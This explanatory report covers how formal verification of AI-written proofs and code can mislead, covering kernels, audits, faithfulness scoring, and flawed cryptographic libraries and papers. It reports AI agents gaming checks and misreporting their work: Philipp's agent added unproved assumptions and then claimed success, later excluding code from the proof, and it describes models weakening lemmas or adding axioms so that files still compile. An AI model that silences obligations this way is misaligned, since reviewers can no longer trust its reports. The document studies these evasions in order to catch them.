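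A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design, so running it would have added no protection here. A second checker helps most when different people wrote it from scratch, and it helps only if the user keeps it up to date.

After the fix, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The search found more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught and the developers have fixed. Lean's public Comparator service now runs nanoda by default, and the developers follow its updates daily. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels and invites anyone to submit another, because a disagreement between two kernels shows that at least one has a bug.

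The Riemann Hypothesis proof went through more of this rechecking than most proofs will. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. A newer checker, con-leche, took a little over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, although five first hit its limit on computing steps. An older version of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it didn't support one of the definitions.

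Nanoda and con-leche checked an exported copy of the proof with no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them. Con-leche also has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Because so many checkers agree, a bug in any one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

### ProsaBuddy's separate audit

Some AI systems now run checks like these before returning a proof. One of them, ProsaBuddy, writes Rocq proofs about real-time systems, in which a late result can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Liu and colleagues wrote formal statements by hand for 24 lemmas from published work on scheduling. ProsaBuddy proved 17, while the best of the five competing systems proved three.

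Liu and colleagues do not accept that a proof is complete just because an agent says so or because the file compiles. An agent might change the lemma, weaken a definition or add an axiom, and the file would still compile. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, had described the same danger to a system safety mailing list: a model replaces the problem with an easier one and proves that instead.

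ProsaBuddy's audit runs separately from the agents and has three steps.

1. Rocq has to accept the submitted file, with no unfinished goals.
2. A script goes through the proof itself and allows only commands that advance it or ask for information. An agent can't declare an axiom halfway through, for example.
3. The script compares everything outside the proof with a copy saved before the agent started. The only permitted change is to import more from two trusted libraries, which the agents can read but not alter.

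Someone who only wants to know that a Rocq proof is valid has to trust the kernel. ProsaBuddy's audit also requires trusting Rocq's compiler, the permitted proof commands, the two libraries, the plug-in that extracts a file's structure, and the audit script. The audit depends on all of these because it examines the source text, whereas the kernel examines the finished proof that the compiler produces from that text. A bug in any of these additional components could let an invalid proof through even if the kernel is sound.

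Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally verified the audit. They keep the tools that agents use to search for proofs out of the trusted base, since bad output from those tools can only waste time. The audit can reject a valid proof, which is less harmful than accepting an invalid one. It does not check whether the 24 statements match the published lemmas, so a mistranslated lemma would pass all three steps.

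### A technical and a credited level

Mickus and Petkevičius score validity and faithfulness separately. Their model, ProofVMM, gives each theorem a technical level for how complete its proof is, and a credited level for how far that proof supports the original claim. Both run from 0 to 4:

- Level 0 is an ordinary written proof.
- Level 1 is a formal statement whose proof is still a placeholder.
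- Level 2 is a proof that depends on unfinished parts.
- Level 3 is a complete proof that the kernel accepts, with only the standard axioms.
- Level 4 also requires the code to meet Mathlib's standards and pass review by its maintainers.

To set the credited level, a person compares the statement with its source and gives it a cap. A faithful statement has a cap of 4, a special case has a cap of 2, and a statement that is weaker or about something else has a cap of 0. The credited level is the technical level or the cap, whichever is lower. (If parts of the proof are unfinished, their caps count too.) The gap between the two scores is

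Δ = technical level − credited level

Mickus and Petkevičius illustrate this with a familiar inequality. For any two real numbers a and b that are at least zero,

√(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2

A complete Lean proof of this statement has a technical level of 3 and a credited level of 3, so Δ = 0. If an agent instead writes the conditions as a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1, the theorem is still true and the kernel accepts a proof of it, so the technical level is still 3. But the theorem no longer covers cases such as a = ½ and b = 8, for which the original inequality gives 2 ≤ 4.25. Because the new statement is weaker than its source, its credited level is capped at 0, and Δ = 3.

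The ESIGN proof had the same fault, because it covered only attackers who never request a signature on the same message twice. A credited level of 0 means that a proof does not establish the original claim, but the theorem it does prove can still be useful, as this weaker result was.

ProofVMM also limits how much a person has to read. Once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, the auditor needs to check only the main statement and the definitions it depends on. An odd helper lemma can't make a faithful main theorem false. This is why people could certify the Riemann Hypothesis proof without reading 17 million lines.

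Mickus and Petkevičius tested the model on a campaign to find faster ways to multiply large integers. People and AI agents contribute Lean proofs through a shared platform. The 289 entries belong to ten missions, each with its own target, and the platform had labelled 87.9 percent of the entries as proved.

| Missions | Platform's label | Technical level | Credited level | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
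| Three constructions from OpenAI | Proved | 3 | 3 | The proofs cover the full claims |
| Round 6 and proposal 62 | Proved | 3 | 2 | The proofs cover only fixed numerical cases of general claims |
| Rounds 7 and 8 | Open | 2 | 2 | The statements are faithful, but one part has no proof yet |
| Proposal 6453 | Open | 2 | 0 | The target leaves out five unproved assumptions that the proposal needs |
| Two further proposals | Open | 1 | 0 | The targets leave out the assumptions that the proposals need |

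Only three of the ten missions had established their full claims. The zeros at the bottom of the table, unlike the zero in the inequality example, occur because the targets are stronger than the claims in their sources. A proof of one of these targets would be welcome, but the existing proposals can't provide it.

One of the authors also worked on proposal 6453 with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none of them brought the target closer to a proof, so the number of checked theorems would have been a badly misleading measure of progress. Some of the theorems described the wrong data because the model had misunderstood what the number 1,152 counted in the project.

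The audit is small, and one person judged the statements. For the three missions with full credit, Mickus and Petkevičius relied on the platform's report that the proofs had passed and did not rerun them.

### Language models as judges of faithfulness

A large project may have hundreds of statements to compare with a paper. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, a system that uses a language model for this job. For each theorem, lemma or definition in a paper, LeanTrail finds up to 20 candidates in the Lean code, and the language model decides whether any of them has the same meaning. A separate program traces placeholders. The language model is never given the result of that trace, so its mistakes can't make an unproved theorem look proved.

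The two checks can have different results. In a project on arithmetic progressions, the paper claims that one constant works in every case, but in the Lean version the constant can change from case to case, which is a weaker claim. Another lemma in the same project has a faithful statement, but its proof depends on a placeholder elsewhere.

Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 items from three projects, after two people familiar with Lean had agreed on the right answers. LeanTrail classified 91.8 percent of the items correctly with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, and 92.5 percent with GPT-6 Sol. These figures look better than they are, because 50 of the items were missing from the Lean code, and both models almost always recognized that.

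With Gemini, the system was wrong 17.9 percent of the time when it reported an item as fully formalized. With GPT-6 Sol, it never made this mistake, but it recognized only 52.4 percent of the fully formalized items, compared with 85.7 percent with Gemini. These percentages are rough because only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized.

GPT-6 Sol's mistakes are the safer kind for someone deciding whether to rely on a proof, because a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, while a false approval may mean that nobody looks at the statement again. Running the same judge several times would not help much, since each model gave the same answer in all three runs for at least 96 of the 98 items. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every approval before relying on it.

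### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

Buzzard's questions concern the main theorem, but readers may assume that Lean has also checked the argument in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this assumption can be wrong.

In one elementary example, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 while p(0) is 1. They asked for a version of the argument in Lean, and ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof showed that the theorem was true, but not that the original argument was correct.

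Such repairs happen because the model revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written argument has a flaw, the model has to find another argument to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues then examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The main theorem is that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof of it. Lemma 8.6 in the paper bounds a solution and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it uses a cruder estimate, which requires m + 5 derivatives. The Lean version of a second bound, on the effect of pressure, includes an additional quantity and is proved with a different argument.

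The Lean code proves the main theorem by its own route, as Bastounis and colleagues say, so none of this casts doubt on the theorem. They say that Lean has not checked the written proof, which therefore needs the same peer review as any other, but they don't claim that it is wrong. A mathematician who cites Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives is relying on the paper alone.

OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly. Its repository describes the code as a formalization of the paper's results, which is accurate for the main theorem but not for this lemma.

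Asher found similar differences in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The code follows the classical strategy, but some of its intermediate results cover only the special curves that the proof needs, while the published versions are more general. AI agents carried out Asher's comparison and found no difference that pointed to a mathematical error in the code or the literature.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is hard in principle. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do that for all cases. Their result rules out a method that works for every text, but people can still compare one lemma with its translation. Bastounis and colleagues did this themselves, and when they asked ChatGPT about Lemma 8.6, it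 found the additional derivative in under four minutes.

In security, a difference between the written proof and the Lean proof matters to anyone who reuses part of the argument. An engineer might read the written proof to learn which checks a protocol needs, then remove one that the proof never uses. If the Lean proof uses a different argument, it may depend on the check that the engineer removed.

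### Proofs that nobody reads

Some critics think a proof has little value if nobody understands it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe OpenAI's release as industrial pollution of mathematics and group their objections under specification, regress and utility. They argue that separating mechanical solving from human understanding produces only "dead logical artifacts".

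Richard De Millo and Richard Lipton first made a version of this argument with Alan Perlis in 1979. They wrote that people come to trust a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. They argued that formal proofs about programs are too long and tedious for this process, so such proofs can't earn the same trust.

Lean cannot confirm that a formal statement matches the informal question behind it. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) uses a regress to explain why. To check the match, a machine would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that version. The process can end only when a person judges that a piece of formal text means what was intended. That judgment is harder when the text is long. Experts can agree on Mathlib's short statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, but a scheduling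 lemma that takes several hundred lines to state leaves far more room for error.

Checking the checkers leads to a similar regress, because a proof that con-leche is sound also needs a checker. The independent kernels help, because a false theorem has to pass all of them.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) agrees that acceptance is social but argues that the critics of 1979 misjudged where that process would lead. People now trust the kernel's result and discuss whether the formal statement is the right one. The Riemann Hypothesis case supports this view. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, written the challenge file and run independent checkers, and no group of referees could have read 17 million lines in that time.

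The record of human review in cryptography is another reason to favour mechanical checking. OCB2's security proof was open to review by other cryptographers for fourteen years before anyone reported the error. A proof checker with a sound kernel would have rejected any attempted proof of OCB2's security, provided the claim was stated faithfully, because the claim was false.

The objection about utility is harder to dismiss. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can rerun the checks on the Riemann Hypothesis and verify the result themselves. But rerunning a check doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Inoue and Minematsu found the flaw in OCB2 by reading its proofs closely, and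 nobody can read 13 million lines of Lean that way.

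## Testing software for what its proof leaves out

Unlike with a mathematical theorem, people can run software and see what happens. This matters because a program with a complete proof can still fail to work with other programs, leak a key through its running time, or give wrong results on a processor its developers never tested it on.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, and reports which faults the proofs missed and how those faults were found.

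### What the agents built and proved

Philipp, who works at the German company secunet, had the agents write in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that is designed for formal analysis. The collection has about 77,700 lines of code. It includes encryption and signature schemes, some designed to resist quantum computers, and programs for secure web connections, private networks, remote login and messaging. Philipp began with GPT-5.5 and switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality.

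GNATprove, the program verifier for SPARK, proved all 49,280 proof obligations, and Philipp also ran about 1,600 tests. A supervisor gave the agents general direction but wrote none of their code, specifications or proofs. About a tenth of the obligations come from a hash map (a data structure for looking up values by key) that a person had written earlier.

For most of the collection, GNATprove proved only that the program has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array or producing a number too large to store. A program with this guarantee can still compute the wrong result. For some parts, GNATprove also proved that the code computes the same function as a ghost model, a simple mathematical version that exists only for the proof. The ghost model for X25519, a key agreement scheme, does arithmetic modulo 2^255 − 19, and the proof shows that the fast code gives the same result.

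| Part | What GNATprove proved | Published test values | Independent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption | Right function | Yes | None |
| X25519 key agreement | Right function | Yes | None |
| Ed25519 signatures | No run-time errors | Yes | None |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FrodoKEM (post-quantum) | No run-time errors | Yes | None |
| XMSS and LMS signatures (post-quantum) | No run-time errors; for LMS, also that a new key's signature verifies | Yes | Reference implementations |
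| TLS 1.3 and messaging client | No run-time errors | Yes | OpenSSL, matrix.org |
| IKEv2, for private networks | No run-time errors | None | strongSwan |
| SSH, for remote login | No run-time errors | None | OpenSSH |
| Certificate authority | Right function for parsing, no run-time errors for signing | None | None of its own; used through TLS |
| Hash map (written by a person) | Right function | None | None |

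None of the protocols has a proof that it follows its standard or that it is secure. Readers can't tell this from the total of 49,280 proof obligations, because an obligation may concern only an array index. The hash map has about 2,800 obligations per thousand lines, and the TLS and messaging code has about 230. Part of the difference is probably that it takes more obligations to prove that the code does what it should than to rule out run-time errors.

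Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. The higher figure comes from FrodoKEM, a scheme for agreeing on keys. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable version, while supervising the agent took about six hours. Including the time spent on review and on writing the agent's instructions lowers the ratio to about 20. As Philipp acknowledges, this is a single comparison with one junior developer. Both versions were proved only to be free of run-time errors, so we can't tell from this comparison how much time agents would save on a proof that FrodoKEM computes the right function.

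### Five layers of checking

The agent starts from a standard or a plain-language description. It writes tests, a specification and the code, then runs GNATprove, which passes each proof obligation to automatic solvers. When a proof fails, the agent gets a precise error message, often with a counterexample, and revises its work. Philipp considers proof the strongest layer because it covers every possible input. The solvers could not prove two of the obligations, one about byte positions in ML-KEM and one about rearranging bits in AES. The agent proved both in Isabelle, whose kernel checked each step.

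Known-answer tests run the code on inputs for which a standard gives the correct output, and compare the results byte by byte. They cover few inputs, but the agent didn't write the answers. If the agent misread the standard and made the same mistake in the code and the specification, the proof will succeed, but the test can still fail. For the post-quantum schemes, these tests provide most of the evidence that the code computes the right function.

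The next layer is interoperability testing, which connects the agent's software to programs that other people wrote from the same standard. Philipp used programs including OpenSSH for remote login and strongSwan for private networks. This was the only layer that tested a whole protocol against independent software. It mostly tests honest use, though, so it can miss security flaws. The Bluetooth devices that Biham and Neumann attacked could still pair with one another.

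Philipp built two existing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, into a test that the agent's code had to pass. The tools look for secrets leaking through running time. The results cover AES, ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the two elliptic-curve schemes. Philipp lists no timing result for ML-DSA, which signs messages with a secret key.

Human review is the only layer that compares the whole specification with the standard. The supervisor also has to judge qualities that no obligation expresses, such as whether the messaging client's interface is pleasant to use.

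### Two defects that passed the proof

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the number of message bits it packs into each coefficient depends on the size. The agent's code always packed two bits, which is right only for the smallest size. GNATprove accepted the code because packing the wrong number of bits caused no run-time error. The known-answer tests for the smallest size also passed, and only those for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

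GNATprove had only shown that FrodoKEM was free of run-time errors. Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the larger problem was that nobody had specified the encoding for the proof at all. If someone had written a ghost model with the right number of bits for each size, the proof would have failed.

The defect in the SSH code was harder to find because Philipp lists no known-answer tests for that part. After the two sides have agreed on a shared secret K, each derives its encryption keys by hashing several values together. The standard specifies this order:

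HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

H is a hash of the opening exchange, X is a letter that distinguishes one key from another, and ‖ joins values end to end. The agent's code put X before H, so its keys would not match those of any standard program.

All obligations passed because nobody had specified the order as a property to prove. The opening exchange with OpenSSH also appeared to work, since that stage depends on H but not on the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed. If Philipp had tested the agent's client only against a server with the same code, both sides would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

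Philipp would like standards bodies to publish machine-readable specifications, so that a swapped field would make a proof obligation fail. Philipp also suggests adding Tamarin to the agent's loop to check secrecy and authentication. Tamarin would help with the protocols' missing security proofs, but Philipp classes the swapped fields as a failure to follow the standard, which needs the machine-readable specifications.

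### Obligations that the agent silenced

In its first version of ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some of the obligations, so it added the missing facts as assumptions and then reported success. GNATprove accepted them because stating assumptions is a legitimate feature of the tool, but a human reviewer caught the problem.

Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped, but then excluded code from the proof in many places, which also removes obligations. Banning all exclusions would not work, because SPARK can't model everything a program needs, such as network connections. Philipp therefore enforces the rule through the written instructions and human review.

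ProsaBuddy's audit automatically blocks some of these evasions by allowing only certain commands inside a proof. Philipp notes that the same behaviour had occurred with AlphaVerus, an earlier system for generating verified code.

An agent can prove 100 percent of the obligations by removing the ones it can't prove, so a reviewer also needs to know which assumptions it added and which code it excluded. Philipp reports that the finished collection assumes no mathematical axioms and names the random number source and network connections as excluded parts.

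### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Philipp's agents wrote new software, but most of the software people depend on already exists. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The company Theorem collaborated on the project.

The properties came from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz already ran such tests on these libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proof project turned the tests' expected results into formal properties, and that Rocq's kernel checked Claude's proofs. For 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, the proofs establish that the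 compiled test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of the test's own assertions.

There are more than 2^500,000,000 of these inputs, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them. Starting from existing tests also reduces the risk that Claude picked a specification for convenience, since it didn't choose what to prove from scratch. Someone still has to check that each formal property matches its test.

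OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports proofs totaling about 180 million lines of Rocq. The proof for one program of 18,000 machine instructions takes about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A proof about a repaired library doesn't protect someone who still runs the old version.

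A library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer. A decompression library could pass the test while producing damaged output, unless the test happened to check that output with an assertion. The result is therefore closer to Philipp's proofs of no run-time errors than to the proofs for AES or X25519. It also covers only the code that the chosen entry points reach, and EconoTimes notes that it does not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

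The proofs assume a simplified computer as well. Each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with all its code in one file, a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program runs) and abnormal hardware behaviour among the remaining risks. The materials Anthropic is publishing include specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, so outsiders can see some of the failures.

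Two smaller parts of the project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of CPython, the usual Python interpreter. That description could be wrong, so the project also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. CPython had the same role in this test as OpenSSH had in Philipp's. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and according to OpenNET, the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

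### libcrux: wrong output from a library promoted as verified

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library with formal proofs for some of its code. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen's promotional material, which described libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance".

In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different public keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. On ARM processors that lack an instruction for speeding up SHA-3 hashing, the library used an unverified fallback. *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), in GitLab's security advisory database, says the fallback passed on the wrong arguments. This corrupted the hashes and led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures. Running the same known-answer tests on both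 kinds of processor should have exposed the fault.

Symbolic Software, a company that audits cryptographic software, criticized Cryspen for fixing the bug without announcing it. It then reported five more faults in Cryspen's libraries. One library accepted malicious public keys that could make the resulting key predictable, although the standard requires a check against this. Another fault allowed a message counter to return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which would make nonces repeat. Ordinary interoperability tests would probably miss both, because honest users don't send such keys and tests rarely send billions of messages.

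Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, taking personal responsibility for the faulty fallback, which had never run on the ARM machines used for testing. Bhargavan wrote that libcrux is only partly verified, that its documentation lists the verified parts, and that bugs tend to appear in the unverified ones. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," Bhargavan wrote, and promised clearer documentation. The reply mentions the fallback and one other bug, but not the repeating nonces or the missing key check.

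Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) answered with three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. One concerns decompression, which turns a d-bit number x back into an approximation of a larger number. The standard rounds to the nearest whole number with this formula, where the brackets mean rounding down:

⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

Cryspen's specification of decompression added 1664 instead of 2^(d−1). Someone had apparently copied the constant from compression, where it is correct because compression divides by 3329. For d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software exaggerates slightly in saying that the two disagree on every input for the sizes in use, since both give 0 when d = 11 and x = 0.

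The running code had the correct formula, so users got correct results. A completed proof would have exposed the mismatch, but Cryspen's build settings made the verifier accept the relevant file without checking it. Another error was a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4095, always fit in a single bit. It remained because the build skipped slow proofs by default, even though the documentation listed the lemma's file as fully verified. Philipp's agent did something similar, but here people had set up the exemptions.

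Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification of all the code. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated job that switched on the slow proofs. Symbolic Software's account is more convincing here because it names settings and files that anyone can inspect. Bhargavan's statement about the verified code is defensible if it refers only to running code with completed proofs, but users could not have told from the documentation which code that was.

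In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) later counted thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, and "vulnerability" is a strong word for them, because at least the three in ML-KEM did not cause errors in the running code. Kobeissi also works for Symbolic Software, which has a commercial interest in showing that verified software needs audits. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and concludes that the two projects differ in how clearly they state what they verified and whether they run the proofs routinely.

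Libcrux itself also produced wrong results. In March 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-q29p-9pfr-j652* (2026) described a fault in its version of SHAKE, a hash function whose output can be any length. When a program asked for more than one block of output at a time, the library discarded the first block. A test that asked for only a few bytes would have passed, much as FrodoKEM passed at its smallest size. GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* describes signature checks that accepted some values above the standard's limit. Valid signatures stay within the limit, so only a test with a deliberately invalid signature could reveal that fault.

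### What still has to be trusted

The first part of the trusted base is the match between the proof and the program. An agent may write a Lean version of existing code and prove theorems about that version. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 did this for one of Anthropic's software packages and produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, call the method excellent for finding bugs, but the proofs cover only the formal model and its specification.

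A compiler then has to translate the source code correctly. GNATprove's results are about SPARK source code, which Philipp compiled with GCC, a compiler that has not been proved correct. Anthropic's project avoided depending on a compiler by proving properties of the compiled program. However, compiling the same library for another processor produces different machine code, which the proof does not cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete compiled program for x86, a type of processor much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model.

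Other tools can fail too. Cryspen uses Hax to translate Rust code into the verifier's language, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) criticizes gaps in that translation. Programs written in Lean rely on its runtime, the code that supports them while they run. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a memory error in the runtime, which the zlib proof did not cover.

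Even a proof about machine code relies on a model of the processor, and an actual chip may behave differently. Philipp's timing tools can detect only leaks that occur in the situations they test, so Philipp describes the timing behaviour as validated rather than proven. Bhargavan offers no guarantee against timing leaks in compiled libcrux code, because the compiler may undo the precautions in the source. Bhargavan advises people who are seriously concerned about such attacks to contact Cryspen before using the library.

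Small unverified parts can still cause most of the problems. HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use, consists of about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. Over nine years, Bhargavan and colleagues twice found errors in the specifications, but users more commonly found bugs in the supporting code. The unverified parts of Philipp's collection include the source of random numbers. GNATprove checks how the rest of the program calls this source, but not whether the numbers are unpredictable. An attacker who could predict them might be able to work out the keys.

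The test data also needs checking. Philipp's agent wrote many of the 1,600 tests itself, and nobody audited them separately. An agent that misunderstands a standard can write the same mistake into both the code and the test. Published test values and independent software provide some protection where they exist, but the SSH code had only OpenSSH to check against. Philipp suggests having several agents work separately from the same standard and comparing their programs. This would help only if the agents make different mistakes, and Philipp thinks it is now cheap enough to test whether they do.

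## Reviewing a proof that no machine has checked

Philipp's agents could test their code against OpenSSH, but a security proof on paper can't be run. A proof assistant's kernel could check a formalized version, but formalizing a proof can take years of expert work, as it did for ML-KEM. Many proofs will therefore be checked only by reading, whether by a person, a language model or both.

Readers of an AI-drafted proof may not know whether anyone has checked it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, sets out four levels of checking for authors to report. At A-0, nobody has checked the reasoning. At A-1, an author or collaborator has checked it; at A-2, an expert who took no part in producing the proof has; and at A-3, a verifier has. Readers of traditional papers could assume A-1 because the authors had worked out the proof themselves,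 but that assumption is unsafe when a model wrote much of the argument. None of the levels covers review by a second model, which is now the easiest kind of review to get.

### The SNARG paper

A SNARG (succinct non-interactive argument) is a short message showing that the answer to a computation is right. For example, if a phone hands a long computation to a cloud server, the server can send a SNARG along with the answer. The phone can check the SNARG far faster than it could repeat the computation.

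Cryptographers can already build SNARGs for NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. But every known method either treats a hash function as an ideal random function, needs assumptions that no computation could refute, or depends on techniques too inefficient to use. In the preprint *SNARGs for NP from LWE*, Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev claimed a construction that needs only a strong form of one standard assumption, learning with errors (LWE). LWE is the assumption that systems of linear equations are hard to solve when each result contains a small random error.

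Their method starts from a long proof that a reader can check by looking at only a few places. It compresses this proof into a short digest, called a shadow, with the help of some random bits r. Suppose two valid proofs, π and π′, are identical at the places the reader looks at. The paper's definition requires them to have the same shadow whatever the random bits are:

Shadow(π, r) = Shadow(π′, r) for every r

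The construction in the same section achieves this for nearly every r, but not all. The exceptions would be harmless if r were always chosen at random. But an attacker could search for a rare value where the shadows differ and use it to get a false statement accepted. The security proof didn't rule this out because it assumed that the shadows always agree.

A language model found the gap. Google's *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) tells the story in a chapter that Guan and Yogev wrote with David Woodruff. They gave the preprint to an internal Google model with a five-step prompt:

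1. Write a review that covers only errors and possible improvements.
2. Criticize that review, verify every derivation and check that each claimed error is real.
3. Revise the review.
4. Criticize it again, and make sure it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Write the final review.

The prompt also told the model to tag every gap or unproved assumption and to call a proof complete only if it had verified every step.

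Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, then read the paper and the model's review. They confirmed that the reduction fails without perfect agreement between the shadows, so the proof does not establish the main theorem. Guan and Yogev accepted this and added a note in red to the preprint. zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptographic systems, reports in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* that Guan announced the bug a few days after the preprint appeared and that neither author knew how to fix it. Guan and Yogev withdrew the claim to have built SNARGs for NP from LWE and kept other parts of the work.

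The finding is well supported, since outside experts and the people whose theorem failed all agreed with it. The method's reliability is much less clear. Jain and Jin noted that the model also produced "noise", meaning other, less relevant issues. zkSecurity points out that this leaves open whether any of those issues were false alarms. Google has not released the model or the full prompt, so outsiders can't repeat the review. The case also comes from a collection of successes, so it doesn't show how many flawed papers the method would pass.

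### Reading a proof step by step

A reviewer could have found the SNARG flaw by comparing the definition, which covers every r, with the construction, which covers nearly every r. This suggests a way to read any security proof. The reviewer lists the properties the proof uses, finds where the construction provides each one, and checks that the version provided is at least as strong as the proof needs.

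In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) describes eight published constructions, found with the help of AI agents, that fail at their stated parameters or claims. Each failure was one level above the supporting assumption, which suggests that reviewers should look there too. A reviewer who checked only whether the problem assumed to be hard really was hard would have missed all eight. One recurring fault was a simulator, an error estimate or a parameter calculation that used a different probability distribution from the one claimed.

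A reviewer may not know the mathematics in a model's draft. Euiwoong Lee, a researcher in algorithms, describes this situation in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*. He asked a model whether a certain random sum always varies by at least a minimum amount. The answer looked sound, but it used measure theory, and Lee's only formal training in analysis was an undergraduate course almost twenty years earlier. He asked for a reference for each nontrivial step, looked up every reference himself, and gave the model what he found. The new version included exact statements of five established results, and Lee could follow it.

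This method reduces the risk that a proof depends on a theorem that doesn't exist or doesn't apply. It makes a draft easier to check, but the reader still has to check it. In the terms of *From Formulation to Articulation*, Lee's reading is level A-1, and an independent specialist would have to read the proof to bring it to A-2.

### Confirming a reported flaw

A developer can confirm a crash reported by a fuzz test by running the input again, but there is no such test for a reported flaw in a proof. Mai, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* that an expert has to judge the flaw by reasoning about assumptions, games, reductions and probability bounds. This makes it hard to train or score an AI auditor, because someone has to decide which of its findings deserve credit.

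Their system, A0, records that decision in three written "books". The audit playbook guides the search for flaws, the answerbook lists the known flaws in each proof used as a test case, and the grading playbook sets out how much credit a finding earns. Experts revise the books whenever they find a case the books don't settle, so each book has a version number. For example, if the auditor reported a real flaw that was missing from the answerbook, grading against the answerbook would penalize a correct finding until an expert ruled on it and updated the answerbook.

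Written rules have an advantage over an unexplained score because other cryptographers can read them and object. But they can't settle disagreements among experts. Shoup and Stern still differ over whether the original OAEP proof was wrong or only proved less than people thought, and whoever writes an answerbook would have to choose between those views. A new proof has no answerbook, so a person must judge whatever the auditor reports about it.

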